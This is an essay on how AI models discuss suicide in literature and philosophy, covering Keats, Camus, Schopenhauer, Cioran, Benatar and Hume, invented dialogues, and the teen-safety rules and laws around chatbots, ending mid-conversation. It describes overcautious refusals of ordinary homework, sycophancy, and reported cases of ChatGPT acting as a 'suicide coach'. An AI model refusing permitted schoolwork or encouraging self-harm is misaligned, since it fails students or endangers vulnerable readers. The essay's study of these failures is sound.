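| | Invented sentence | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The speaker imagines dying while the bird sings, then realises that he would no longer hear it." | This is plain analysis, with both the wish and the second thought |
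| 2 | "The soft, slow sounds make the wish seem restful, until the stanza ends on the blunt word 'sod'." | The sentence explains how Keats makes the wish attractive and how he breaks the spell |
| 3 | "Keats shows how restful death can seem to someone who is worn out." | The second thought is gone, and the speaker is now "someone", who could be the reader |
| 4 | "Keats understood that death is a rest." | The assistant is now making the claim itself |
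| 5 | "You hear what Keats heard, and that's why this poem feels like yours." | The reader has taken the speaker's place |

The assistant starts romanticising death in the fourth sentence. "Understood" is a factive verb, which means that anyone who says "Keats understood that death is a rest" is also saying that death is a rest. "Imagines" and "believes", the kind of verb that keeps the third sentence safe, don't imply this. A quick test is to add "but he may be wrong", which makes sense after "The speaker believes that death is a rest" but contradicts the fourth sentence. The assistant doesn't have to add those words every time it describes a speaker's view, as long as it could do so without contradicting itself.

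This test is seriously limited because it looks at one sentence at a time. The third sentence passes, and it would be fine in a student's essay. But twenty similar sentences in a row, with no mention of the speaker's second thought, would amount to a case for dying, even if the assistant never endorsed anything. The fifth sentence also passes because it makes no claim about death. It would be a harmless compliment on its own, but after the fourth sentence it implies that the reader shares Keats's supposed insight. A developer who tests an assistant only on single replies could easily miss these effects.

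### Letting the beauty be felt

Some critics would find this too cautious. They would say that anyone who doesn't feel the attraction of Keats's stanza hasn't understood it, and that an assistant that hurries on to the second thought is protecting people from the poem. They have a point, because "sod" is shocking only after such lovely lines. An assistant that plays down the attraction misreads the stanza, and a depressed reader who loves the poem will notice.

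But the second sentence in the table draws the reader back to the sounds, where the beauty is, without playing anything down. An assistant can also praise the stanza outright, because admiring lines about death doesn't mean endorsing death, just as admiring a war poem doesn't mean endorsing war. If a reader asks whether the stanza is beautiful, the assistant could reply, "Yes, I think it's one of the best he wrote. Which line do you keep coming back to?"

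An assistant should be much more careful about writing beautiful sentences of its own about death. This is a loss, since some of the best critics write in the mood of the work they are discussing, and a plain explanation can't do everything their prose does. But a critic publishes one essay for everybody, while an assistant writes a new reply to each message and tends to match the sender's mood. For a reader who may be at risk, plainer prose seems worth the loss, especially as the reader can still read the literature itself.

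## How should an assistant discuss philosophy that questions whether life is worth living?

Readers can love Keats's ode without agreeing that death is a rest, because Keats is describing a speaker's wish. A philosopher who offers an argument wants readers to agree, and anyone who accepts the premises is supposed to accept the conclusion. An assistant that explains the premises well can therefore seem to recommend the conclusion, even if it starts every sentence with "Hume argues that."

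An argument is also harder to keep at a distance than a story. In *The Bell Jar*, Esther is certain that nothing in her own life will change, and the plot later contradicts her. A philosopher's conclusion that all human lives are bad applies to the reader's life too. With no plot to contradict that conclusion, the assistant may have to supply a good objection instead.

Some of the best-known works on the subject don't recommend suicide, although people often assume they do. Even Albert Camus made this mistake, though nobody seems to have measured how common it is. If a reader who is considering suicide believes that a great philosopher endorsed it, an accurate account of the book can protect them.

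### Camus and Schopenhauer

*The Myth of Sisyphus* opens by calling suicide the one truly serious philosophical problem, and a reader who stops there could easily think Camus considers suicide legitimate. In the preface to the English edition, *The Myth Of Sisyphus And Other Essays*, Camus (1955) writes that suicide "is not legitimate" even for someone who doesn't believe in God. He calls the book "a lucid invitation to live and to create".

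Camus argues that people want the world to make sense and that it doesn't. He calls this mismatch the absurd, and asks whether someone who recognises it should go on living. In his view, it doesn't follow from life having no meaning that it isn't worth living, although many people assume that it does. He also argues that suicide wouldn't resolve the mismatch, since it only removes the person who noticed it. He recommends revolt instead, which means living as fully as possible without pretending that the absurd has gone away. At the end of *The Myth of Sisyphus*, he asks us to imagine Sisyphus happy, although the gods have condemned him to push a rock uphill for ever.

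In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Camus distinguishes between judging life meaningless and judging it not worth living, and this is probably the most useful part of the essay for an at-risk reader. Someone who says "Camus proved that life is meaningless, so there's no point going on" has drawn a conclusion that Camus argues against throughout the essay.

A serious objection to Camus is that revolt seems to depend on some value. If nothing matters, it isn't obvious why courage or honesty should. Camus may therefore not have proved that we must go on living, but the opposite conclusion doesn't follow, because without values there is no reason to prefer death either.

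An assistant can describe a book accurately without defending everything in it. Camus writes that if a friend spoke coldly to someone on the day of their suicide, the friend is the guilty one. A bereaved reader could take this deeply to heart. The assistant should say that the claim is unfair, and can add that Camus says a few lines earlier that a suicide has many causes.

Camus misreads Arthur Schopenhauer, the German pessimist. He repeats a joke that Schopenhauer praised suicide while sitting at a well-laid table. But *Arthur Schopenhauer*, a selection from the philosopher's writings, includes a passage calling suicide "a vain and foolish act".

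Schopenhauer thought that a single blind striving, which he called the will to live, lies behind everything in nature, and that each person is one brief appearance of it. He believed that suffering is inseparable from life because wanting never ends. But he argued that suicide brings no release, since a person who dies by suicide still wants life and is dissatisfied only with the conditions of their own life. The death destroys one appearance of the will and leaves the will itself untouched, much as a rainbow remains while the drops that form it change. In his view, release comes only from ceasing to want, as saints and ascetics do.

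Schopenhauer's view of suicide is easy to misunderstand. His short essay on the subject mostly attacks the clergy for treating suicide as a crime, and his own objection takes up only a couple of paragraphs near the end. He asks readers to compare how they would feel on hearing that a friend had committed a theft with the grief and sympathy they would feel if the friend had died by suicide. A reader could agree with him about sympathy and miss that he still thought suicide was a mistake.

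Schopenhauer admits that his only moral objection to suicide depends on accepting the ascetic ideal. Most modern readers don't believe in his cosmic will, so the argument is weak for them. It would also be cruel to tell someone in pain that suffering is good for them because it may teach them to stop wanting things.

Schopenhauer's remark that suicidal people want life on different terms is plausible even without his metaphysics. *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping*, a study of suicidal crises, cites earlier research in which 95% of people with suicidal thoughts said a main reason for the thoughts was the wish to escape painful feelings. An assistant discussing Schopenhauer can ask the reader what they would want to be different. The answer might be something another person can help with.

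### Cioran's consolation

The Romanian-born essayist Emil Cioran wrote some of the bleakest aphorisms of the twentieth century, and critics accused him of arguing for suicide but being too inconsistent to act on it. He rejected the charge in a 1983 interview with Weiss. He thought people should not kill themselves. Knowing that he could leave life had made it bearable for him, so he had kept putting off the decision.

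Trujillo (2021), in *The Benefits of Being a Suicidal Curmudgeon*, reconstructs two arguments from the aphorisms. The first is that because the world is meaningless, suicide would be meaningless too and could achieve nothing. The second is that thinking about suicide makes people freer and less attached to their failures, which helps them to live. Trujillo recommends this outlook to "strong minds", a description that may not fit a reader in crisis.

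The second argument depends partly on a factual claim, that the thought of suicide brings relief. Scott and Brown (2025) tested a similar claim in *Revisiting the Affect Regulation Model of Suicide Ideation*. They asked 140 young adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour about their thoughts and moods seven times a day for three weeks. When a person's suicidal thoughts increased, their mood tended to be worse about two hours later. Suicidal thoughts also tended to increase after worse moods, so each could make the other worse.

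The study can't rule out relief that lasts only a few minutes, and it measured suicidal thoughts in general, not Cioran's deliberate use of them. Some people may have found the idea consoling, as he did. But the results are a good reason for an assistant to explain his view without recommending it as a way of coping. An assistant that told a distressed reader to keep suicide in mind as an option would be giving dangerous advice based on one man's experience.

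In the interview, Cioran also describes a 25-year-old engineer who had become obsessed with suicide and asked to meet him because of his books. They walked around the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris for three hours, discussing suicide from every side. Cioran thought he had helped a little in such meetings, but he then suggested that they not see each other again, and we don't learn from the interview what became of the engineer. When someone asks an assistant about Cioran's books, the question may sometimes lead to a similar conversation.

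Cioran told Weiss that philosophy had been no help in his worst despair, which he connected with years of severe insomnia. Literature gave him no answers either, but it described states like his. By his account, the insomnia ended after he bought a bicycle and began riding a hundred kilometres a day.

### Benatar and the two questions

The South African philosopher David Benatar defends anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism* sets out his two main arguments. The first depends on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

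| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody misses it |

If all four entries are right, never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Benatar supports the asymmetry by pointing out that it explains why most people think we have a duty not to create a child who would suffer terribly, but no duty to create one who would be happy. His second argument is that human psychology makes most people think their lives are much better than they are.

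Benatar argues that no life is worth starting, and a depressed reader may conclude that they would be better off dead. But he sets a different standard for whether a life is worth continuing, and he accepts that some lives meet it. Similarly, someone can wish they had never begun a degree and still have good reason to finish it.

The table shows why the asymmetry doesn't directly apply to someone who is already alive. Missing pleasures are "not bad" only where nobody exists to miss them. The reader exists, so losing friendships and other pleasures by dying would be a loss to them. An assistant can say this to a frightened reader without taking a position on whether people should have children.

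Some philosophers doubt that Benatar can maintain this position. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better No Longer to Be* that anyone who accepts his premises must also accept that ending life is preferable to continuing it. Benatar's second argument creates the greater difficulty, because if lives are as bad as he says, it is less clear that death deprives people of much. In *Better to Return Whence We Came*, Sullivan-Bissett distinguishes the claim that ending life is preferable from the stronger claim that anyone is required to die.

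An assistant shouldn't hide this dispute from a philosophy student. But an unbelievable conclusion can be a reason to reject the premises that lead to it. Leak, who has written about whether death is a loss on Benatar's view, notes that another philosopher has suggested this. Smuts (2013), in *To Be or Never to Have Been*, attacks the premises themselves and argues that a life rich in objectively good things is a benefit overall to the person who lives it. Even if Benatar were right about most lives, we would still know very little about how a particular reader's next ten years will go.

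### Hume, the hard case

Describing the other four accurately mostly helps the reader. David Hume, the Scottish philosopher, did argue that suicide can be permissible, and an assistant would be lying if it said he opposed suicide as Camus did.

In *Of Suicide*, Hume argues that if suicide is wrong, it must break a duty to God, to other people or to oneself. Most of the essay is about the duty to God. Religious critics of suicide said that the length of a life is for God to decide. Hume answers that everything in nature follows laws God made, and that people interfere with nature whenever they build a house or step out of the way of a falling stone. He argues that if it were wrong to shorten a life because God had fixed its length, it would be just as wrong to lengthen one.

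This is a strong reply to one religious argument, but it shows only that suicide isn't forbidden for that particular reason. Refuting a bad argument against suicide doesn't give anyone a reason to die.

Hume's essay also considers what we owe other people. He says that someone who withdraws from life merely stops doing good, and that duties to society are limited. He then suggests that the death of a person who has become a burden could even be praiseworthy, and that most people tempted by suicide are in something like that position. For a suicidal reader this is the most dangerous passage in any of these works, and it is badly argued. Hume counts what a person contributes to the public but leaves out the people who would grieve. He also assumes that people can tell whether they are a burden, although feeling like one is a recognised sign of suicidal thinking and often has little to do with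 what the family feels.

On duty to oneself, Hume claims that nobody has ever given up a life worth keeping, because the natural fear of death is too strong for small motives to overcome. But a temporary state of mind can overcome it too. He explains suicides without an obvious misfortune by an "incurable" gloominess of temper, which sounds a lot like depression, which is often treatable. He also remarks that people whose friends prevent a suicide seldom try again. He attributes this to fear, but it could equally be because the wish to die had passed, in which case some of those people nearly lost lives that were worth keeping.

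In the 1750s, Hume withdrew the essay before publication, and it circulated in secret for years. In 1783 an anonymous editor published it openly in *Essays on Suicide and the Immortality of the Soul*, with notes billed on the title page as an antidote to Hume's poison. In the best of these notes, the editor points out that nobody can know how long a sorrow will last or judge their own importance to others. Both points hold without the editor's religion. Much of the rest is scolding. The editor calls suicide the blackest of treasons, and a reader who is already ashamed would probably stop reading there.

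An assistant can use the editor's method without the tone. It should give Hume's actual position and the replies to it in the same answer, because the reader may never ask a follow-up question. A student writing an essay needs both the passage about burdens and the case against it. With a reader who may be at risk, the assistant needn't volunteer that passage and should never help strengthen the argument.

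The assistant should also decline to apply the argument to the reader. It can discuss whether Hume's reasoning is valid, but applying his conclusion to anyone requires judging whether that person is a burden or has a life worth keeping, and the assistant hardly knows the reader. If the reader makes that judgment themselves, as in "Hume is describing me", the conversation is now about the reader.

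### Does depression make pessimism more convincing?

A depressed person may follow every step of Benatar's reasoning and still judge his premises poorly. The claim that most lives are bad can seem obvious to someone whose own life feels unbearable and who struggles to recall happier times.

Some research connects depression with agreement with anti-natalist views. In *What's up with anti-natalists*, Schönegger (2021) asked 194 Americans recruited online to complete a 20-question depression scale and rate their agreement with four anti-natalist arguments or statements. The correlation between the two scores was 0.54, so differences in depression could statistically account for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the differences in agreement.

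Total agreement scores could range from 4 to 20, with 12 as the neutral point. The average was 11.2, which is slight disagreement. Based on the published averages and spreads, a person with a depression score of about 52, just above the level usually associated with depression, would be expected to score about 13.6, which is slight agreement. The correlation doesn't mean that depressed people generally become convinced anti-natalists.

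It also can't show whether depression makes the arguments more persuasive or thinking about them lowers people's mood. Schönegger considers a third possibility, depressive realism, in which mildly depressed people see some things more accurately because they lack the usual optimism. The evidence for this is limited, with small effects that come largely from laboratory tasks, such as judging how much a button controls a light. Schönegger leans towards thinking that depression makes people worse judges of these arguments, but says the data can't settle the question.

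The study has other weaknesses. Schönegger excluded 82 of the original 276 respondents because they couldn't summarise what they had just read. Agreement was more closely related to psychopathic traits than to depression, which suggests that the questions may partly have measured a general hostility to life. *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* criticises this and other early studies for using questions that nobody had properly tested. All the respondents were members of the public, so the result isn't evidence about Benatar or other philosophers.

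It would be easy to misuse this research by telling pessimists "you only think that because you're depressed" instead of answering their arguments. The origin of a belief doesn't make it false, and moods can influence cheerful people's beliefs too. Benatar's second argument is that ordinary good spirits distort how people judge their lives. *The ethics of positive thinking in healthcare* treats pessimism and optimism as rival positions in a very old philosophical debate, and a doctor who regards one of them as a symptom has taken a side without arguing for it.

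A reader's low mood doesn't make a theory about human life wrong, but it is a very good reason not to make an irreversible decision, because their judgment may change when the mood does. A sound argument will still be sound next spring, so the reader loses nothing by waiting to see whether it looks the same then. An assistant can raise this without insulting the reader by asking, "Does the argument seem as convincing to you on a better day?"

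### Should the assistant take a side?

With most readers, the assistant can teach philosophy in the ordinary way. It can give the best version of each position and the best reply, and let people make up their own minds. The difficulty comes when someone writes something like this invented message:

> "I can't find the hole in Benatar's argument, and lately I can't see why I should keep going."

The assistant might stay neutral and explain what Benatar's defenders and critics would say. This respects the reader's intelligence and would suit the first half of the message well. It would be a terrible answer to the second half, because it treats whether this person should live as a topic on which reasonable people differ. Sycophancy can also tilt a balanced summary towards the reader's view.

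Open disagreement is more honest. The assistant can say that it thinks the argument fails to show what the reader fears, and explain the difference between starting a life and continuing one. Many people who are drawn to philosophy would rather have a real objection than sympathy. But debating requires the reader to defend the case for dying, and they may get better at it. They may also win, especially if the assistant concedes points too easily, and take that as proof, even though their reasons for living shouldn't depend on whether an assistant can refute Benatar.

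It is also unclear how much the argument itself contributes to a reader's despair. Camus thought that people rarely kill themselves as a result of reflection, and Cioran found philosophy useless in despair. They drew on experience and observation, not research, but the finding about escape from painful feelings is consistent with their views. If a reader's pain came first and Benatar's argument later seemed to explain it, refuting the argument would not relieve the pain.

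The assistant could instead set the argument aside and ask how the reader is doing. There is indirect but encouraging evidence for this. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, researchers checked in with participants whose answers to regular questionnaires suggested a risk of suicide. About 68% of participants believed that a check-in had reduced their suicidal thinking at least somewhat, though only 20% called the reduction moderate and none called it extreme. Participants were recalling contact with a human researcher, and they had not been discussing philosophy. But the reader may feel that the assistant has treated a serious thought as a symptom and changed the subject.

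No study seems to have compared the three approaches, so the choice between them is a matter of judgment. The best answer is probably to take a side on one question and leave the other open. Whether it is wrong to have children is a philosophical question, and an assistant can be neutral about it with anyone. It shouldn't be neutral about whether the person it is talking to should die. It can say so briefly, without a lecture, and then ask directly about suicide:

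> "I think the argument has a gap. Even if Benatar were right about starting a life, that wouldn't show that yours isn't worth continuing. But I'm more concerned that you said you can't see why you should keep going. When you feel that way, are you having thoughts of suicide?"

This reply gives the reader one real objection to show that the assistant took the argument seriously, but it doesn't invite them to respond to the objection before they answer the question. If they say no, the two can return to Benatar's argument and debate it properly. If they say yes, or reply only with a counterargument, the assistant should focus on how the person is doing and leave the argument for later.

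## What do developers' rules and the law require?

Most of the advice so far is a matter of judgment, but AI companies also publish rules for their assistants, and some American states have passed laws. Two invented requests help to show how much these settle. One is from a 15-year-old:

> "I have to write an essay on whether Friar Laurence is to blame for the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet*. Can you help?"

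The other is from an adult:

> "I'm writing a short story about a man who dies by suicide and the brother who has to clear out his flat. Can you help me write it?"

Neither message contains any sign that the sender is at risk.

### OpenAI's rules for all ages

OpenAI gives each instruction in its *Model Spec* a level of authority. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) puts the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at root level, which means nobody can override it, not even outside developers or OpenAI itself when it sends the model further instructions. User-level rules are defaults that people can change by asking. OpenAI added rules for teenagers in December 2025 and updated them in August 2026.

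Under the root-level ban, the model should also respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to someone's life, even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide. One of OpenAI's examples is a person who suggests that everyone might be better off without them, which is very close to the invented remark about Gregor Samsa's family.

OpenAI's guidance on mental health is only a user-level default. Under it, the model should acknowledge people's feelings and suggest support where appropriate, without diagnosing them or offering unrealistic reassurance. The model should "never change or quit the conversation", and OpenAI gives an uncomfortable change of subject as an example of a bad reply. By contrast, some of these conversations would end under the Gemini policy that Saltz and Leibowicz described.

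The self-harm rule does not mention fiction, so what the model can write in the adult's story depends partly on other rules. The model must not give detailed, usable steps for harmful activities in any context, but it can write about the man's death and his brother's grief.

Another rule lets the model translate, summarise or correct text that a user supplies, even if it would not normally write such text itself. The adult could paste in a finished draft and ask for help with the grammar. The model may not add missing details or correct dangerous ones. The exception also doesn't override OpenAI's other policies, so it wouldn't let the model polish a suicidal person's farewell note. It is less clear whether the model may write a farewell note for the character in the story, because the self-harm rule doesn't mention such notes.

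In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult who wants to write a story depicting a suicide (Altman, 2025). He described this as treating adults like adults.

His wording is awkward because "by default" could suggest that a story makes instructions acceptable. Under the Model Spec published the following month, an adult can have the story, but the limits on instructions still apply.

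### Three answers for teenagers

In the same post, Altman said OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, "even in a creative writing setting". Taken literally, that would rule out helping with the *Romeo and Juliet* essay, because assessing Friar Laurence's responsibility for two suicides requires discussing them. Altman didn't mention homework, and may have been thinking only of stories and personal conversations.

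OpenAI issued narrower, formal rules three months later. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI had shown an early draft to the American Psychological Association, which wants developers to be more protective of younger users and trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI.

Under the December principles, the model must not romanticise suicide or self-harm or give instructions for either. OpenAI applies this to teenagers even when the context is "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". CDO Magazine points out that people often use such contexts to get around a model's rules. The principles still allow discussion. An assistant can explain how Friar Laurence's plan fails, how the feud and bad luck contribute to the deaths, and why blaming one person would be too simple, because none of this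 romanticises the deaths or gives instructions for suicide.

An essay question about how Shakespeare makes the lovers' deaths seem noble would be harder. The principles don't define romanticising, so it isn't clear whether explaining the play's romantic treatment of death would count. It shouldn't if the assistant keeps its own view separate from the play's, as it can with Keats's nightingale. But the assistant must also err on the side of caution when uncertain, and if it took this too far, it might refuse a normal question.

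OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint adds a third wording. In the Japanese edition, OpenAI says it will strengthen protections so that AI does not "depict or encourage" suicide or self-harm for users under 18. "Depict" could cover a plot summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, or only graphic scenes. The blueprint sets out OpenAI's goals for young people across its products, so the December principles are a better guide to how the model should answer a particular question.

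The December principles restrict some ordinary schoolwork. The model can't take part in immersive romantic roleplay with a teenager, or in violent roleplay in the first person, even if nothing graphic happens. ChatGPT might therefore be unable to play Juliet for a pupil rehearsing Romeo's part, although the balcony scene is on the syllabus. It could still explain the lines or suggest how an actor might say them.

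When the model has to decline a request, it should acknowledge the teenager's concern, offer a safer alternative and suggest a trusted adult or a professional. It shouldn't teach teenagers to hide symptoms or dangerous behaviour from the people who look after them. Confiding in them could be difficult for someone like Berman's student Olivia, who feared her parents' reaction to therapy. The model can also suggest teachers, counsellors and helplines, so it doesn't have to insist on parents.

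The current version, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), came out in August. Fortune (2026) reports that it has stronger restrictions on suicide and self-harm content. OpenAI says the protections should reduce exposure to harmful material while preserving teenagers' ability to "learn, create, and explore", which suggests that it does not intend to block set texts. OpenAI has also strengthened its rules on emotional dependence. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. Both rules are relevant to the Gordon case, although Gordon was an adult.

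The 15-year-old may meet another obstacle, unrelated to suicide. If ChatGPT for Teens detects someone trying to take a shortcut with an assignment, it can redirect them to Study Mode, which guides students with questions instead of giving answers. That suits an essay on Friar Laurence, provided the questions are about the play, such as "What else could the Friar have done?" It could be a mistake to ask a pupil whose state of mind is unknown, "What would you have done in Juliet's place?"

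### Who gets the teenagers' rules?

OpenAI applies the teenage rules to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, and to anyone its software estimates to be under 18 based on how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says the company uses the under-18 version if it is unsure or has too little information. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that misclassified adults can verify their age to leave the teenage version.

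Even a fairly accurate system would misclassify many adults if most users are adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system correctly classifies 90% of teenagers and 90% of adults. It would give the teenage version to 90 teenagers and 90 adults, so half of the people using that version would be adults. The other 10 teenagers would get the adult version.

A more cautious system would place more adults in the teenage version. If it caught 95 of the 100 teenagers but misclassified 20% of the adults, the teenage version would contain 180 adults, almost two-thirds of its users. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the effect of using the teenage version whenever there is doubt.

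Adults who talk about school books might be especially likely to be misclassified as minors, though this is a guess. Someone who rereads *Romeo and Juliet* at 40 may ask much the same questions as a pupil. An adult who has been depressed might have to prove their age to discuss *The Bell Jar* frankly, and might dislike handing over an identity document just after talking about their illness.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* warns that age prediction can be wrong and that the content protections can't ensure every reply is appropriate. The system could also mistake a 15-year-old for an adult, and would then apply the adult rules when helping them with a story about suicide. An assistant therefore shouldn't rely only on the account's classification. If someone mentions their Year 10 English teacher, for example, that is relevant evidence of their age.

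Age also affects what happens if someone says they are suicidal. Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. In October 2025, OpenAI described a more limited response, in which parents may receive an alert in rare cases when its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. Parents can't otherwise read the conversations.

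Human review should help with literature, because a person can see that a despairing speech comes from *Hamlet*. But it also means a stranger may read what a pupil wrote, so an assistant that asks a teenager about suicidal thoughts must not promise that the answer will stay private.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out values and a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The prohibitions don't include discussing suicide. When a request is ambiguous, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that is best overall. This is a sensible way to think about the three people asking about Esther.

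Under the constitution, Claude must weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone will use a story to get harmful information. Claude would probably help with the adult's story but leave out details of the method. A user can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. This would suit the adult who finds Plath consoling and is tired of hearing about therapists. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should always point them to emergency services or basic safety information, even if the business using Claude has told it not to.

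The 15-year-old shouldn't use Claude's own website, because Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. The company looks for users who reveal that they are younger and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. A pupil could still use Claude through another company's app. Claude should adapt its answers there if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but it shouldn't guess someone's age from weak evidence such as an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, since adults study Shakespeare too.

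Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app say that Gemini should not produce instructions for suicide or self-harm, and that context matters, including whether a response has an educational or artistic purpose. On that basis, Gemini should help with both the essay and the story. A separate safety system that ends conversations could still interrupt either one.

| Rules | The 15-year-old's essay | The adult's story |
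|---|---|---|
| Altman's post, September 2025 | Not allowed, if taken literally | Allowed |
| Model Spec, October 2025, with the teenage rules of December | Allowed, without romanticising or instructions | Allowed, without instructions; a character's farewell note is unclear |
| OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, Japanese edition | Unclear, because "depict" could cover a plot summary | Does not apply |
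| Anthropic's constitution | A matter of judgment in other companies' apps; Claude's own site is for adults | Probably allowed, without details of the method |
| Google's Gemini guidelines | Allowed, as education | Allowed, as art, without instructions |

A company can also set different rules for its own app than for other businesses that use its models. OpenAI offers outside developers a set of teen safety policies, but those developers build their own products. A pupil who uses a homework app might therefore get a different answer from one who uses ChatGPT, even if both use the same model.

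### The law

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the law most directly relevant to these conversations. It applies to "companion chatbots", defined broadly as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. The law excludes some products, such as customer service bots, but a general assistant that people confide in could well qualify as one.

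A company that operates a companion chatbot must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the company must publish details of it on its website. From July 1, 2027, the company must also report its protocols and the number of referrals it made to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. People who suffer an injury because of a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

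If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and, in a long conversation, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

SB 243 doesn't define suicide content or make an exception for literature, so a cautious lawyer could read the duty to prevent "suicide" content as covering *Romeo and Juliet*. That reading would be strange, since the law is meant to protect users from harm and also calls for chatbots to respond when someone mentions suicide. The duty to refer people to crisis services is clearer. It depends on what the user expresses, and neither the pupil nor the short story writer has expressed suicidal thoughts. Anthropic goes further than this duty when it shows its banner to people discussing fiction about suicide.

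New York has had a similar law since November 5, 2025. Companies that offer AI companions there must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. They must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on chatbots for children. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom supported the aim but feared that the bill's broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using these products altogether.

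Another California law, AB 1043, may make it easier to know who is a minor. From January 1, 2027, it requires operating system companies to ask for a user's age or date of birth when someone sets up a device, and to give apps the user's age range. Developers who receive that information will find it harder to argue that they didn't know a user was a minor. They will probably also have less need to guess a user's age from what the user reads, although children can give a false age and families share devices.

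### Too loose or too strict?

Altman published his post around the time of a Senate hearing on chatbots. *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that bereaved parents told Congress that ChatGPT had gradually moved from schoolwork to their child's private life. An opinion piece on Magzter criticises Altman for putting users' freedom ahead of firm commands that might stop the chatbot from talking about self-harm. The writer also objects to the exception for adults' fiction and is sceptical about age restrictions.

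The critics are right that calling a conversation a "story" or "homework" can't make it safe. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reports that, according to court filings in the Raine case, ChatGPT mentioned suicide more than 1,200 times and OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages for self-harm without ending a session or alerting anyone. If those allegations are accurate, the company failed to act on warnings it already had, and a ban on fiction would not have fixed that.

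The case for keeping some limits on adults' stories is stronger. A developer can't verify that a person is a novelist, and an adult in crisis may use a character to talk about their own plans. The assistant should therefore notice if the request changes as the conversation develops, for example if the writer starts asking which method would work or says that the man in the story is really them.

The rules could also be too strict for teenagers. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide with anyone under 18 would be of little use in a course like McNemee's, and a pupil who was struggling might conclude that even Shakespeare is off limits. Pupils would still have to write the essay, and might turn to an app with weaker safeguards. Adults whom the software mistakenly classified as under 18 would be refused too.

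OpenAI's December principles largely avoid this conflict. They prohibit romanticising and instructions, which the parents have good reason to fear, and allow the analysis that schools require. But Altman's post and the Teen Safety Blueprint can both be read more strictly, so teachers can't be sure what ChatGPT is supposed to do.

This matters because models don't always follow the rules. OpenAI says the Model Spec is a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can't cover every situation. It hopes that publishing the document will help people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or deliberate. If ChatGPT refused to discuss *Romeo and Juliet* with a 15-year-old, the December principles would suggest that the refusal was a mistake, but Altman's post would suggest that it was deliberate.

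OpenAI could settle the question by adding a worked example about a set text to its rules for teenagers. Its system cards now include tests of how models respond to under-18s in difficult cases involving self-harm, and it could add tests with ordinary English homework. A model that correctly refused to give self-harm instructions would then still fail the homework tests if it also refused to help with an essay on Friar Laurence.

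## What does a good conversation look like, turn by turn?

Rules can allow an assistant to discuss *The Bell Jar* but leave open what it should write when the reader replies. The four conversations below are invented. Research supports some of the assistant's replies, and others rest only on judgment.

### A student with an essay on *The Bell Jar*

A student writes:

> "My essay question is whether Esther's recovery is convincing. I'm saying no, because she thinks the bell jar could come down again. Is that enough?"

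The assistant answers:

> "It's your best evidence, but you also need to deal with the best evidence against your argument. Some of it is easy to miss in the first chapter, where Esther, telling the story years later, mentions that she got better and has a baby. Near the end, she listens to her own heart beating at the funeral of Joan, a fellow patient who died by suicide. You could argue that Plath shows a real recovery but won't promise that it will last, which is harder to refute than a flat no."

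The reply mentions Joan's suicide because the argument needs it, and leaves out how she died because the argument doesn't need that. It gives no crisis line, since the student has shown no sign of distress. The next message is a better test of the assistant's restraint:

> "ok that's way better. this essay is literally killing me lol"

A nervous assistant might respond to "killing me" with a helpline. This one writes:

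> "Then let's make it shorter. You could write two paragraphs on the bell jar coming back and two on the evidence against your argument, then pick a side. Which half do you want to start with?"

Clinicians would probably approve of this approach. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA-MH, a set of criteria for rating how chatbots talk to people who may be suicidal. A chatbot that raises an alarm when there is no sign of risk is rated "suboptimal". Missing a real sign is worse and counts as high potential for harm.

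But these criteria don't measure whether the student got good help. If a conversation contains no sign of risk and no false alarm, every rating is "not relevant", whether the literary criticism is excellent or useless. An English teacher would have to judge the criticism.

### A reader who feels understood by *No Longer Human*

Osamu Dazai's novel *No Longer Human* (1948) consists mostly of the notebooks of Yozo, who is terrified of other people and hides it by clowning. He comes to believe that he no longer counts as a human being. An adult writes:

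> "No Longer Human is the only book that's ever understood me."

The assistant replies:

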